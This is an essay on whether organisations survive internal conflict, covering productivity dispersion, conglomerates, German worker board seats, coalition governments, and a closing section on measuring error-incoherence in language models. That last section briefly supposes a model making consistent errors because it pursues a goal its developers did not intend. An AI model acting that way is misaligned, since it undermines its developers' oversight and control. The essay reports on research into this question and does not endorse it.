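Differences in productivity between competitors give a rough idea of how much waste a firm can survive. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey *What Determines Productivity?* reports that in a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Less productive plants are more likely to close, but the gap shows that this selection still leaves a wide range of performance.

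Suppose that the logarithm of productivity in such an industry follows a bell curve, and that the 90th percentile is 1.92 times the 10th. A conflict that reduced a median plant's output by 10% would still leave it more productive than about 34% of plants. This overstates how much loss a plant can withstand, because some of the measured gap comes from errors in the data and differences in prices, and a firm with thin profit margins might not survive such a loss. But conflict is only one of many things that make firms differ, and a well-run division or a good product can easily make up for it.

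The gaps also last. Syverson reports that a plant typically keeps 60% to 80% of its productivity advantage from one year to the next. After five years, a plant that keeps 80% each year has about a third of its advantage left, and one that keeps 60% has about 8%. Plants therefore change places fairly quickly, while the industry still has good and bad performers.

Chance weakens selection further. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, around a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would be playing after a thousand years. All of them would have lasted by luck alone. A company that has lasted a century with feuding divisions may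 also have been lucky, and luck averages out less among large companies than among mice or flies because there are far fewer of them.

Scharfstein's conglomerates give some direct evidence of selection. By 1994 only 53 of the 165 (32%) were still independent and diversified. Another 55 had sold off unrelated divisions to focus on one core business, and 57 had been bought by other companies or, in two cases, liquidated. The companies that refocused also began to invest more like independent firms. This turnover is high, equivalent to losing about 7% of the remaining conglomerates each year for 15 years. There is no comparison group, though, and many single-business companies also changed hands in the 1980s takeover wave.

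If internal conflict led to the breakup of conglomerates, it seldom did so by bankrupting the whole company. Executives sold divisions, or acquirers bought diversified companies and broke them up. Someone had to notice the waste and expect to profit from removing it, unlike in the slow replacement of one kind of organism by another. Building conglomerates became fashionable in the 1960s, but large-scale dismantling began only about two decades later.

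The changes in investment after spin-offs make it hard to argue that surviving conflict is harmless. In companies with unrelated businesses, conflict most likely lasted because selection was weak, since those companies had the least to gain from staying together and many eventually split up. In companies with related businesses, the benefits of size and sharing probably outweigh the harm from conflict. Stronger competition would not necessarily remove conflict there, because a company that broke itself up to end it would also lose those benefits. According to Hund and colleagues, more than 75% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, are diversified.

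## German company boards shared by workers and shareholders

Conglomerates are hard to use as evidence about internal conflict, because executives choose which businesses to combine and can sell the ones that cause trouble. German law comes closer to an experiment. It reserves seats for workers on the boards of some companies, and for small stock corporations this depends on whether the company was founded before or after 10 August 1994.

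The arrangement is known as codetermination. A German stock corporation has two boards. The executive board runs the business from day to day, while the supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay, can dismiss them, and often has to approve large investments. In companies with about 500 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board. In larger ones they elect half, but the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, has an extra vote to break ties. (Large coal and steel companies have had full parity since 1951.)

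The tie-break favors shareholders on near-parity boards, but workers still have much more power there than on boards where they hold a third of the seats. If a board of 20 splits 10 to 10, the chair's extra vote decides for the shareholders. If one shareholder director sides with the workers, the workers win 11 to 9. On a nine-seat board with three worker directors, two shareholder directors would have to change sides to give the workers a majority.

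### Two predictions of harm

Jensen and Meckling (1979), in *Rights and Production Functions*, analysed firms in which the law gives workers a share of control. They predicted that workers would start "eating it up" by turning the firm's assets into income for themselves until investors stopped supplying capital (quoted in Jäger and Schoefer, 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*).

Economists call the underlying problem hold-up. Suppose a machine costs €100,000 and will bring in €115,000, but the owners could resell it for only €40,000 once it is in place. Suppose also that workers can claim a quarter of whatever it brings in above its resale value. They get €18,750, which leaves the owners with €96,250, less than they paid. The owners foresee this and don't buy the machine, although it would have made €15,000 for the two sides together. In the model that Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020),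 in *Labor in the Boardroom*, use, owners buy only if the machine brings in at least

c + (c − c′) × φ/(1 − φ),

where c is its price, c′ its resale value and φ the workers' share. Here that is €120,000. If board seats raise φ, investment should fall.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that investors own most large firms partly because they want much the same thing, and that workers own few because their interests are more mixed. The blog antidismal (2018) quotes his account of the German system, which guaranteed separate seats to wage earners, salaried staff and managers. Hansmann thought that if voting can hardly settle disputes among employees, it is even less likely to settle those between employees and investors. In *The End of History for Corporate Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman describe a growing view that sharing control with workers usually leads to inefficient decisions, paralysis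 or weak boards.

A mixed board could have circular preferences, like the three-person committee in the first section. Suppose a founding family, a bank and the workers each hold three of the nine seats, and disagree in the same way about whether to expand abroad, modernize the home plant or pay a dividend. Whichever option the board picks, six of the nine directors would prefer one of the others.

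This cannot happen if one owner controls all six shareholder seats, because the board then follows that owner's ranking whatever the workers want. Many German companies come close to this. Gorton and Schmid (2000), in *Class Struggle inside the Firm*, studied large stock corporations between 1989 and 1993 and found that 63% had a single owner with at least half of the shareholder votes. Concentrated ownership may be one reason the predicted cycles have not appeared. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021), a Columbia Law School site, describes relations on these boards as fairly harmonious and attributes this partly to the directors' legal duty to put the corporation's interests above those of the people who elected them.

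### The reform of 1994

Before the reform, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the supervisory board, unless one family owned the whole company. The government wanted to abolish this rule for all stock corporations with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. In late May 1994 they compromised. Existing corporations kept their worker directors, partly because politicians believed these companies had learned to operate with them. Corporations registered from 10 August did not need any unless they grew past 500 employees.

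An older corporation cannot escape the rule by re-founding itself. Some shareholders challenged the cutoff date in court as arbitrary, which suggests they considered worker directors costly. Germany's constitutional court upheld the cutoff in 2014.

Jäger and colleagues compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after it. They made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, to account for firms' ages and the economic conditions when they started. Founders do not seem to have timed their registration to avoid the rule, since there was no rush of new corporations just after the cutoff. The reform reduced workers' share of seats on the boards of newer companies. In listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29.9% of the seats if the company was founded before 1994 and 3.0% if it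 was founded later.

Worker directors did not noticeably raise wages. Compared with what other firms would pay the same people, pay was between 0.4% and 2.3% higher in the older corporations, and the more precise estimates rule out an effect above 4%. Workers also did not get a larger share of a firm's success. Among the younger corporations, 10% more value added (output minus bought-in materials and services) per worker went with about 0.7% higher pay, and the relationship was much the same in the older ones.

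Investment did not fall either. The older corporations had more fixed capital, such as buildings, equipment and patents, with an estimated 56% to 80% more per worker. These estimates are very uncertain, and only some are statistically significant at the 5% level, but they are in the opposite direction from the hold-up prediction.

The evidence on productivity is weaker. An earlier draft, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), used a larger sample of company accounts and reported less outsourcing and 16% to 21% more value added per worker. In the 2020 version, the effect on outsourcing is close to zero and value added per worker is 2% to 8% higher. The later estimates are imprecise, and are compatible with a loss of nearly a fifth or a gain of about a third. They therefore can't rule out a 10% loss from conflict, which would be substantial.

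Survival is easier to measure, because the researchers had records of nearly all new German companies. About half of the corporations in each group still existed after 20 years. The older group survived slightly better in the first five years, but the older limited liability companies did too, so worker directors were probably not the reason.

### Lower share values under near-parity

The reform allows a comparison between having no worker directors and having a minority of them, mostly in small companies. Gorton and Schmid compared large companies in which workers had half the seats with those in which they had a third. The ratio of market value to book value (the value of the shareholders' stake according to the accounts) was 26% lower on average in the companies where workers had half the seats.

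Every near-parity company has more than 2,000 employees, so this difference could be an effect of size. Gorton and Schmid first used a flexible curve to remove the part of the ratio that size could explain. But they measured size by stock market value, which could itself produce a discount. If two companies have the same market value, the one with more employees probably has more assets in its accounts, and therefore a lower ratio. The discount remained when they measured size by sales or number of employees instead, although in those tests they assumed a simpler relationship with size. The result is worth taking seriously, but it is less secure than a comparison based on founding dates.

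A share price can also fall without a loss to the whole firm. Gorton and Schmid offer two explanations for the lower price. Workers might take more of the firm's surplus, which would mostly move money from shareholders to workers. Or they might use the firm as insurance, resisting layoffs and wage cuts in bad years, which could prevent useful restructuring. The period they studied included German reunification, when many western workers feared competition from cheap labour in the east. An older study of 68 companies, by Felix FitzRoy and Kornelius Kraft, found that near-parity boards reduced productivity by 19.7%, but Gorton and Schmid say the early studies had small samples and mixed results.

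### Finland and France

In 1991, Finland gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. Jäger and Schoefer report that this raised wages slightly and labour productivity by more, with no sign of harm to investment or company survival. Finnish companies and their workers negotiate the form of representation, which often involves sharing information but gives workers little formal power. The gains may therefore come from what workers and managers learn from each other rather than from giving another faction votes.

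Since 2015, France has required companies with more than 1,000 employees to have worker directors. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025) studied this change in *A Seat at the Table*, using linked records of employers and employees. According to Jäger and Schoefer, the results resemble those from Germany and Finland, even though French workers and employers have much more hostile relations. Jäger and Schoefer also compared countries before and after ten major European reforms and found no significant effect on wages, productivity growth or economic growth, but these estimates are much less precise than those based on individual firms.

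### Why worker directors do so little damage

The simplest explanation is that worker representatives have too little power. Shareholders can outvote them, and supervisory boards do not set wages directly. Stronger forms of codetermination seem to have larger effects. Share values were lower under near-parity, and Jan Svejnar found a 6% increase in wages after coal and steel companies adopted full parity in 1951. But their lack of power does not explain why minority representation would increase investment, if it does.

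Bargaining could explain that. Worker directors can influence both whether the company buys a machine and how it divides the income. In the hold-up example, the workers could offer to take €7,000 instead of €18,750. The owners would then keep €108,000 from a machine that cost €100,000, so they would buy it. The workers would get €7,000 instead of nothing.

Once the machine was in place, the workers would have a reason to break this agreement, just as the subagents P and Q had a reason to veto swaps they had agreed to allow. Repeated dealing can give the workers a reason to keep it. If the owners would never buy another machine after a broken promise, the workers would choose between €18,750 once and €7,000 for each machine. Ignoring interest, keeping the agreement earns the workers more if they expect at least three machines. Worker directors usually also serve on works councils, the elected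 bodies that deal with management over working hours and dismissals, so they have many chances to earn or lose trust.

Most supervisory board votes are reportedly unanimous, but this does not show that bargaining works, because a minority that is sure to lose has little reason to force a vote. The French results suggest that trust is not essential. The workers' weak position on the board is probably the main reason shared boards have not done the expected harm, and bargaining is a plausible explanation for the extra capital.

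A less flattering explanation for the extra capital is that managers and workers both prefer to keep money inside the firm, at the shareholders' expense. Managers get a larger company to run and workers get safer jobs. Jäger and colleagues found no effect on profits, but they had no data on dividends, so they could not test this explanation properly.

### Competition under a legal mandate

Workers and owners disagree about pay and layoffs whether or not workers have board seats. The younger German corporations could still have works councils and agreements with unions. The reform changed whether workers had votes on the supervisory board, so the estimates measure the effect of those votes rather than the effect of having internal conflict at all.

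Codetermination's long survival in Germany is not evidence that it is efficient, because the law requires it. Hansmann observed that hardly any firms, in Germany or elsewhere, had adopted such a system voluntarily. Jensen and Meckling concluded from the lack of voluntary adoption that it must be inefficient. Richard Freeman and Edward Lazear replied that a system can be good for the firm as a whole but bad for its owners. Suppose a firm creates €100 million a year, of which the owners keep €60 million. If worker directors raised the total to €105 million but cut the owners' part to €57 million, the owners would refuse them, even though the workers would gain more than the owners lost. Investors select the arrangement that pays them most, which need not be the one that loses the least to conflict.

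The evidence on how much owners dislike codetermination is mixed. Gorton and Schmid suspect that it is one reason why so many German businesses are partnerships, which don't need worker directors. But Finnish companies did not stay just below the size at which the rules begin, and German founders did not delay registration in 1994 to avoid them. Small German stock corporations founded since that year's reform don't show what owners would choose, because the law does not let them add worker directors.

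The law stops the older corporations from removing their worker directors, but it does not protect them from competitors. If giving workers a third of the board seats put these corporations at a serious disadvantage, they should have failed at a higher rate than the younger ones. Over 20 years, the two groups failed at about the same rate.

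## Governments made of rival parties

The parties in a coalition government run the state together for a few years and then campaign against each other, often for the same voters. Workers and shareholders on a German supervisory board also want different things, but they don't compete for each other's seats. A government in a parliamentary democracy can stay in office only while parliament tolerates it, and in most of these democracies no party wins a majority alone, so parties have little choice but to govern together. Improta (2023), in *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe*, counted 698 cabinets in 20 countries between 1945 and 2021, about 70% of which were coalitions.

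### Consistent parties, inconsistent governments

Suppose three parties govern together and any two can outvote the third. They have a €12 billion surplus, which they can use to cut taxes, raise pensions or repay debt.

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Tax cut | Debt | Pensions |
| Social Democrats | Pensions | Tax cut | Debt |
| Conservatives | Debt | Pensions | Tax cut |

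The tax cut beats debt repayment by two parties to one, debt repayment beats pensions, and pensions beat the tax cut. The government's preferences are circular, like those of the three-person committee in the first section. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

An agenda rule can stop the cycling. The parties might vote on two budgets, put the winner against the third, and then stop. If they start with debt against pensions, debt wins and then loses to the tax cut. If they start with the tax cut against debt, the tax cut wins and then loses to pensions. The budget that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the result.

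That assumes the parties don't look ahead. When the tax cut enters last, the Conservatives can foresee that voting for debt repayment will lead to the tax cut, which they like least. They do better to vote for pensions in the first round, and pensions then beat the tax cut. The order still decides the outcome, but a different budget wins.

Cycles arise only from particular patterns of disagreement. If three parties ranked three budgets at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations (about 6%) would produce one. No cycle can occur if the budgets differ only in size and each party prefers whatever is nearer to its favourite, because the middle party's favourite then beats the others. Cycles become possible when parties disagree about several issues at once. Müller, Bäck and Hellström (2023) report in *Coalition dynamics* that such disagreement is increasingly common in Western Europe,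 where the left–right divide has weakened and new issues have become more important.

Groups can also be inconsistent about facts and reasons. Suppose the parties agree to build a railway if and only if it would pay for itself and the state can afford it.

| Party | Would it pay for itself? | Can the state afford it? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Yes | No | No |
| Social Democrats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
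| Conservatives | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each party is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for building the railway and refuses to build it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2001) proved that changing the voting rule cannot solve it in general. They considered procedures that accept any combination of consistent views, give every member equal weight, and settle every question by the same rule, based only on the members' answers to that question. No such procedure always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

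A government therefore has to give up one of these conditions. The parties could stop treating all three questions alike, and vote only on the two reasons, which means building the railway, or only on the conclusion, which means not building it. Or they could give up equal weight and let the finance minister decide. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) describes a case where majority voting does give consistent answers. This happens when the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The three parties can't be lined up this way on the railway.

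### A ministry for each party

Coalitions usually divide up the ministries, which can also prevent cycles. In the 1990s the political scientists Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle proposed that each minister has something close to dictatorial power within a department. If the Liberals hold the finance ministry, they cut taxes without a vote among the three parties. Each division of ministries therefore leads to predictable policies, which the parties can compare before deciding whether to govern together.

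This makes policy steady, but it can leave both parties worse off than they need to be. Suppose a farmers' party runs the agriculture ministry and a green party runs the environment ministry. Each minister has a favourite policy that is worth 5 to their own party and −8 to the other. If both go ahead, each party ends up with 5 − 8 = −3. A milder version of each policy is worth 4 to the minister's party and −3 to the other, so if both ministers choose it, each party ends up with 4 − 3 = 1. But whatever the other minister does, each minister gains 1 for their own party by switching from the milder version to the full one. Both therefore choose the full version, and each party gets −3 instead of 1.

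So the partners have a reason to agree on the milder policies, but each is also tempted to break the agreement. Müller and colleagues contrast Laver and Shepsle's model with one in which parties negotiate such compromises and then enforce them. Most evidence about which model is right is indirect, because researchers can rarely observe what happens between ministers.

### Watching the partner's ministers

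Many coalitions write their compromises down before they take office. Müller and colleagues describe a study by Matthew Bergman and others, who counted economic reforms in 11 Western European countries from 1978 to 2017. Among coalitions with no more parties than they needed for a majority, those with a written agreement passed more reforms. Agreements also reduced how much ideological disagreement hindered reform. They may do less to help a government last. Erik Damgaard found that written agreements made little difference to a government's survival, while strong commitments to coalition discipline helped coalitions avoid ending in conflict. Other studies have found that arrangements for managing conflict do make cabinets last longer.

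A coalition agreement cannot settle the details of every bill, and the minister who drafts a bill knows more about it than the other parties do. Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg argued that coalition parties use parliamentary committees to get the information they lack. In their 2005 study of about 300 government bills in Germany and the Netherlands, parliament changed a bill more when the governing parties disagreed more about its subject. This is what we would expect if ministers keep favouring their own party and their partners keep correcting them. The conflict continues, but enforcement limits its effect, as with a suppressed driver in a fruit fly.

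Parties also place junior ministers in departments that a partner runs, chair the committees that oversee those departments, and question the partner's ministers in parliament. This takes time that a single-party government could spend on other work.

The final sanction is to leave and bring the government down. A party that does this gives up its ministries, and former partners tend to avoid it when they form later coalitions. But leaving becomes more attractive as the next election approaches. Suppose being in government is worth 1 unit a month to a small party, and leaving over a popular issue would win it votes worth 8 units. With 30 months left, the party would lose a net 22 units by leaving, but with six months left it would gain 2. Coalition parties do become more competitive towards the end of a term, and their speeches and press releases increasingly emphasize their own positions.

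### How long coalitions last

Most researchers count a cabinet as new after every election and whenever the prime minister or the set of governing parties changes. Improta reports that Italian governments have lasted almost a year on average, and German governments three years.

Governments with a majority generally last longer than those without one, and single-party cabinets last longer than coalitions. Dodd, in *Party Coalitions in Multiparty Parliaments*, argued that the number of parties matters less than whether the coalition needs all of them. A minimum winning coalition loses its majority if any party leaves. An oversized coalition, which includes a party it doesn't need, is less durable, presumably because the others can keep their majority without that party. Later work broadly supports the finding that minimum winning coalitions outlast oversized ones, yet Improta found that oversized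 coalitions were more common (31% of cabinets, against 28.5%).

A minority government is less likely to fall early if other parties promise to support it. Krauss and Thürk, in *It's time we rescued minority governments from their reputation for instability*, compared 471 governments in 30 countries since 1977. Minority governments that had to find votes bill by bill fell sooner than majority governments. Those with a public, written agreement with a supporting party lasted as long as majority governments.

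The clearest evidence that disagreement itself makes governments fragile is how coalitions fare when the economy worsens. *How is Government Stability Affected by the State of the Economy* (2017) covers about 430 cabinets in 18 Western European countries between 1945 and 2013. It analyzes coalition and single-party governments separately, and counts a cabinet as failing early if it calls an early election or is replaced without one. For minority coalitions, each percentage-point rise in unemployment during the cabinet's term multiplied the risk of an early election by 1.49. For majority coalitions, a three-point rise in inflation increased the risk of replacement by about 26%. Single-party governments showed little sign of being affected.

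A plausible reason is that a crisis makes the parties renegotiate. In January 2009, during Iceland's banking collapse, the Social Democrats demanded to lead the government as a condition of staying in it. The coalition broke up, and they formed a new one with the Greens. A party that governs alone has no partner to make such a demand, though its own factions may quarrel.

The contrast between coalitions and single parties is less certain than these figures suggest. Only about a tenth of Improta's cabinets were minority coalitions. If the share is similar in the 2017 study, its largest effect is based on around 45 governments. Also, an effect can be clear in one group and unclear in another without the two effects being different. Factors other than disagreement also make a crisis hard to handle. *Government instability and the state* (2018) finds that rising unemployment shortens the life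 of cabinets only in countries where the civil service is relatively ineffective or corrupt.

Chance also affects how long a government lasts. Political scientists used to argue over whether cabinets fall because of their make-up or because of unpredictable events. *A Unified Model of Cabinet Dissolution in Parliamentary Democracies* (King, Alt and colleagues, 1990) combined the two explanations. In a simple version, a cabinet's make-up sets its monthly risk of falling, and chance determines when it falls. At a risk of 3% a month, 23% of cabinets last four years, compared with 48% at a risk of 1.5%. Many divided governments will therefore outlast more united ones.

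### Do coalitions spend or borrow more?

Roubini and Sachs (1988), in *Political and Economic Determinants of Budget Deficits in the Industrial Democracies*, found larger deficits in countries with short-lived governments and many parties in the ruling coalition. When growth slowed after 1973, these countries took longer to bring their deficits down. Roubini and Sachs (1989), in *Government Spending and Budget Deficits in the Industrial Economies*, attribute the delay to the difficulty of getting several governing parties to agree.

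This finding is hard to interpret because of how they measured weak government. According to *Government Fragmentation and Fiscal Policy Outcomes*, they scored single-party majorities lowest, then small coalitions, then large coalitions, and minority governments highest. Suppose the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and deficits average 2% of national income under every kind of majority government but 4% under minority governments. A straight line fitted to these four averages rises by 0.6 percentage points at each step, as if adding parties increased borrowing, although majority coalitions borrow no more than single-party majorities. Per-Anders Edin and Henry Ohlsson separated the categories in 1991 and found that nearly all of the effect came from minority governments.

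*The Hard Business of Balancing Budgets*, a study of 17 industrial countries, also finds that multi-party governments have no more trouble with deficits than single-party ones. Deficits rose in election years because governments avoided raising taxes.

Coalitions might still spend more and raise taxes to pay for it. Suppose two coalition parties each represent a quarter of taxpayers, and each controls a ministry that can approve a €100 million project for its own voters. A party's voters pay only €25 million of the cost, so the party approves the project even if it is worth just €30 million to them. If both parties do this, each group of voters pays €50 million for something worth €30 million. A single party that represented both groups would approve neither project, because its voters would pay €50 million for each.

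Kathleen Bawn and Frances Rosenbluth found in 2006 that public spending in 17 European countries between 1970 and 1998 was a larger share of national income when more parties were in government. Martin and Vanberg later found, in 15 European countries, that strict budget rules could contain this effect. The evidence that coalitions spend more therefore seems better than the evidence that they borrow more. Higher spending is still an uncertain measure of waste, because some of the extra money may go to voters whose needs a single governing party would have ignored.

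### Switzerland and Germany

In both Switzerland and Germany, rival parties share power and the constitution limits government borrowing, but their governments have dealt with conflict very differently.

The Swiss government, the Federal Council, has seven members. In 1959 the four largest parties divided the seats by what became known as the magic formula. The Free Democrats, the Catholic conservatives and the Social Democrats got two each, and a farmers' party, which later became the Swiss People's Party, got one. These parties or their successors hold the seats today, but the People's Party now has two and the Catholic conservatives' successor has one.

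The parties disagree about taxes, immigration and relations with the European Union, and they have no coalition agreement. But parliament elects each councillor separately for four years and cannot dismiss them during that term. The council cannot dissolve parliament either, so a party that loses an argument in the council can't threaten to bring down the government. Councillors decide by majority in private and are expected to defend the result in public, while their parties remain free to oppose it.

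Keeping a large party out would also be risky, because 50,000 citizens can force a referendum on any new law. The Social Democrats left the council in 1953, after voters rejected their finance minister's tax plans, and returned six years later, when the formula began. The People's Party went into opposition in 2007, when parliament replaced its most prominent councillor, Christoph Blocher, with a more moderate member of the party. It disowned its remaining councillors but returned about a year later, and the government carried on throughout.

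Decisions can be very slow. Swiss voters put maternity insurance into the constitution in 1945, but paid leave began only in 2005. Voters rejected several earlier schemes, so the council explains only part of the delay. Swiss public debt is below 40% of national income, while Germany's is above 60%, so sharing power does not seem to have made the state spend recklessly.

In Germany, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Free Democrats (FDP) formed a coalition in December 2021, with an agreement of more than 170 pages. The Social Democrats wanted to protect social spending and the Greens wanted climate investment, while the FDP opposed higher taxes and insisted on keeping to the borrowing limit. The coalition reconciled these aims partly by moving €60 billion of unused pandemic credit into a climate fund. The constitutional court voided the transfer in November 2023. The money had worked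 like the slack that Cyert and March described in firms, and without it at least one party had to give up some of what it wanted.

Each party in the coalition could block the others, so the government got stuck rather than cycling between budgets. On 29 October 2024, Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, met industry leaders while the FDP held its own meeting with business groups. A few days later, a paper became public in which the FDP's finance minister, Christian Lindner, called for tax cuts and a slower climate policy. On 6 November, Scholz asked Lindner to suspend the borrowing limit, citing the war in Ukraine, and dismissed him when he refused. The FDP then left the government. A document the party released later that month showed that its staff had already been planning to leave.

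Scholz lost a confidence vote in December, and Germany ran on provisional budget rules for much of 2025. All three parties lost votes in the February election. The FDP fell from about 11% to 4.3%, below the 5% it needed to stay in parliament. Before the new parliament met, the old one relaxed the borrowing limit for defence and allowed €500 billion of borrowing for infrastructure. This gave the next coalition some of the budget slack that the last one had lost.

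The Swiss parties may disagree as much as the German ones did, but they have much less to gain by walking out. The comparison is imperfect, because Switzerland had no budget shock like the court's decision. A Swiss council lasts four years largely because nobody has the power to end it sooner, so how long a government lasts is a poor measure of how well its parties agree.

### What voters select

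For governments, being "selected against" can mean that a cabinet falls, that its parties lose votes, or that coalitions become rarer. One of these often happens without the others.

The fall of a cabinet is much milder than the death of an organism. *Replacing Cabinet Ministers* (Huber and Martinez Gallardo, 2008) distinguishes the survival of governments from the survival of their ministers, and the two are often only weakly related. Andrea Pedrazzani and Francesco Zucchini, as described by Müller and colleagues, found that a replacement cabinet often closely resembles the one before it. Pew Research Center found that Belgium, Italy and five other European countries averaged at least two changes of government per election term. Yet the Christian Democrats sat in every Italian government from the end of the Second World War until 1994.

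Most studies find that governing in a coalition loses a party votes more often than it gains them. Some evidence suggests that a party can avoid this by leaving over a policy dispute, which shows voters what it stands for, but recent cases offer little support for the idea. Norway's Centre Party left its coalition with Labour in January 2025 over European energy rules, and its vote fell from 13.5% at the previous election to 5.6% that September. Both the Centre Party and the FDP were already polling badly before they left, so leaving may have made little difference.

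But voting out the parties in a coalition does not end coalition government. In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders's Freedom Party left a four-party coalition in June 2025 in a dispute over asylum. At the October election, the four parties fell from 88 of the 150 seats to 52. Another coalition took office early in 2026, and one of its three parties had belonged to the previous coalition. The German election also led to another coalition. The Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party came first with 208 of 630 seats, so they needed a partner, and they chose the Social Democrats, who had led the coalition that collapsed.

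Norway fits the coherence argument better. Labour governed alone after the Centre Party left, recovered in the polls and won the election with 28% of the vote. Part of the recovery probably came from the return of Jens Stoltenberg, a popular former prime minister, as finance minister. Labour still needs votes from other parties in parliament, so much of the bargaining has moved there from the cabinet.

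Coalitions keep forming because proportional electoral rules give seats to many parties, whether or not the last coalition governed well. Cabinets don't reproduce, so the closest thing to inheritance would be parties copying arrangements that worked before. Müller and colleagues think this is likely but say nobody has studied it rigorously. Voters may also accept some conflict in return for being represented. New Zealanders voted for proportional representation in 1993 after nearly always having single-party governments.

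The survival of coalition government is therefore weak evidence that internal conflict can withstand competition. Unlike the t haplotype, which has to spread faster than selection removes it, a coalition can form whenever no party wins an election outright. Comparing kinds of cabinet is more informative and gives the coherence argument some support, since coalitions seem to break up more easily than single-party governments when the economy gets worse.

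## How coherent language models are when measured

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had volunteers come up with 60 entities, including organisms, well-known people, organizations and AI models. Five raters sorted the whole list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence. In each of these categories, the entities rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

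The survey was a pilot study that measured opinions. Most raters researched neuroscience or machine learning. They largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed widely. One reason may be that the question combined several things: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A large company might do badly on the first and still waste very little. Sohl-Dickstein also noted that people understand a crow's behaviour less well than a sea anemone's, so they may mistake their own confusion for incoherence in the crow. The AI models on the list are long out of date, so the survey matters mainly for the experiments it led to.

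### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A team that included Sohl-Dickstein later tested the idea on language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

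error-incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance).

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, as it might if it were pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. A score of 1 means its mistakes follow no pattern across attempts.

The exact calculation uses logarithms of probabilities. But Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) show in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that when each answer is a single letter, the result is close to a ratio of two counts. The numerator is the number of answers, across all questions, that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question. The denominator is the total number of wrong answers.

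Suppose a model answers two questions 30 times each. It gets the first question right 24 times and wrong 6 times. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer 27 times and the right answer 3 times. Across both questions, it departs from its most common answer 6 + 3 = 9 times and is wrong 6 + 27 = 33 times, so its error-incoherence is 9/33, or 27%. Error-incoherence would be 100% on the first question alone and 11% on the second.

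Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models in mid-2025, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations that matter for safety. The models also tried to fix bugs in real software, and the researchers recorded which automated checks each attempt passed.

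In all of these tests, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty could explain this, since hard questions may both take longer and produce scattered mistakes. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question, grouping them by whether they were longer or shorter than the model's median for that question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes scattered mistakes, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused.

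Averaging several answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. If the two contribute equally to a model's error, averaging four answers cuts the variance to a quarter and lowers error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. An AI agent often can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, but the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence also rose with size among small models trained to imitate a simple optimization procedure step by step.

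### Why a nearly perfect model can score badly

The paper came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. In February 2026, the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticized both the measure and the conclusions. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model makes hardly any errors, but its error-incoherence is close to 1 because nearly all of its error is variance. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. The post also points out that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger.

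A member of the research team agreed with some of these points. The researcher said the team had studied only whether a model's errors are consistent across separate attempts, and that calling this "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. The researcher also said some of the team's writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety. In the revised paper and blog post, Hägele and colleagues replaced "incoherence" with the narrower term "error-incoherence".

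This flaw in the measure can make larger models look less coherent when they are not. Suppose a larger model answers the two questions above, getting the first right 28 times out of 30 and the second right 25 times out of 30. It departs from its most common answer 7 times instead of 9, and it is wrong 7 times instead of 33. Its error-incoherence is 7/7, or 100%, up from 27%, even though the larger model is more accurate and more consistent.

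Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data for three families of models using four other measures of consistency, such as how often two answers to the same question differ. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures improved from the smallest model to the largest in every family. So the evidence that larger language models are less consistent is weak.

The finding about long reasoning holds up better, because when long and short attempts are equally accurate, higher error-incoherence means the answers vary more.

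### Contradictory answers

A model's answers can vary for reasons other than incoherence. It may read an ambiguous question differently each time or have no preference between the options. In one test, GPT-4o had to choose which country's citizens to save, and its choices varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

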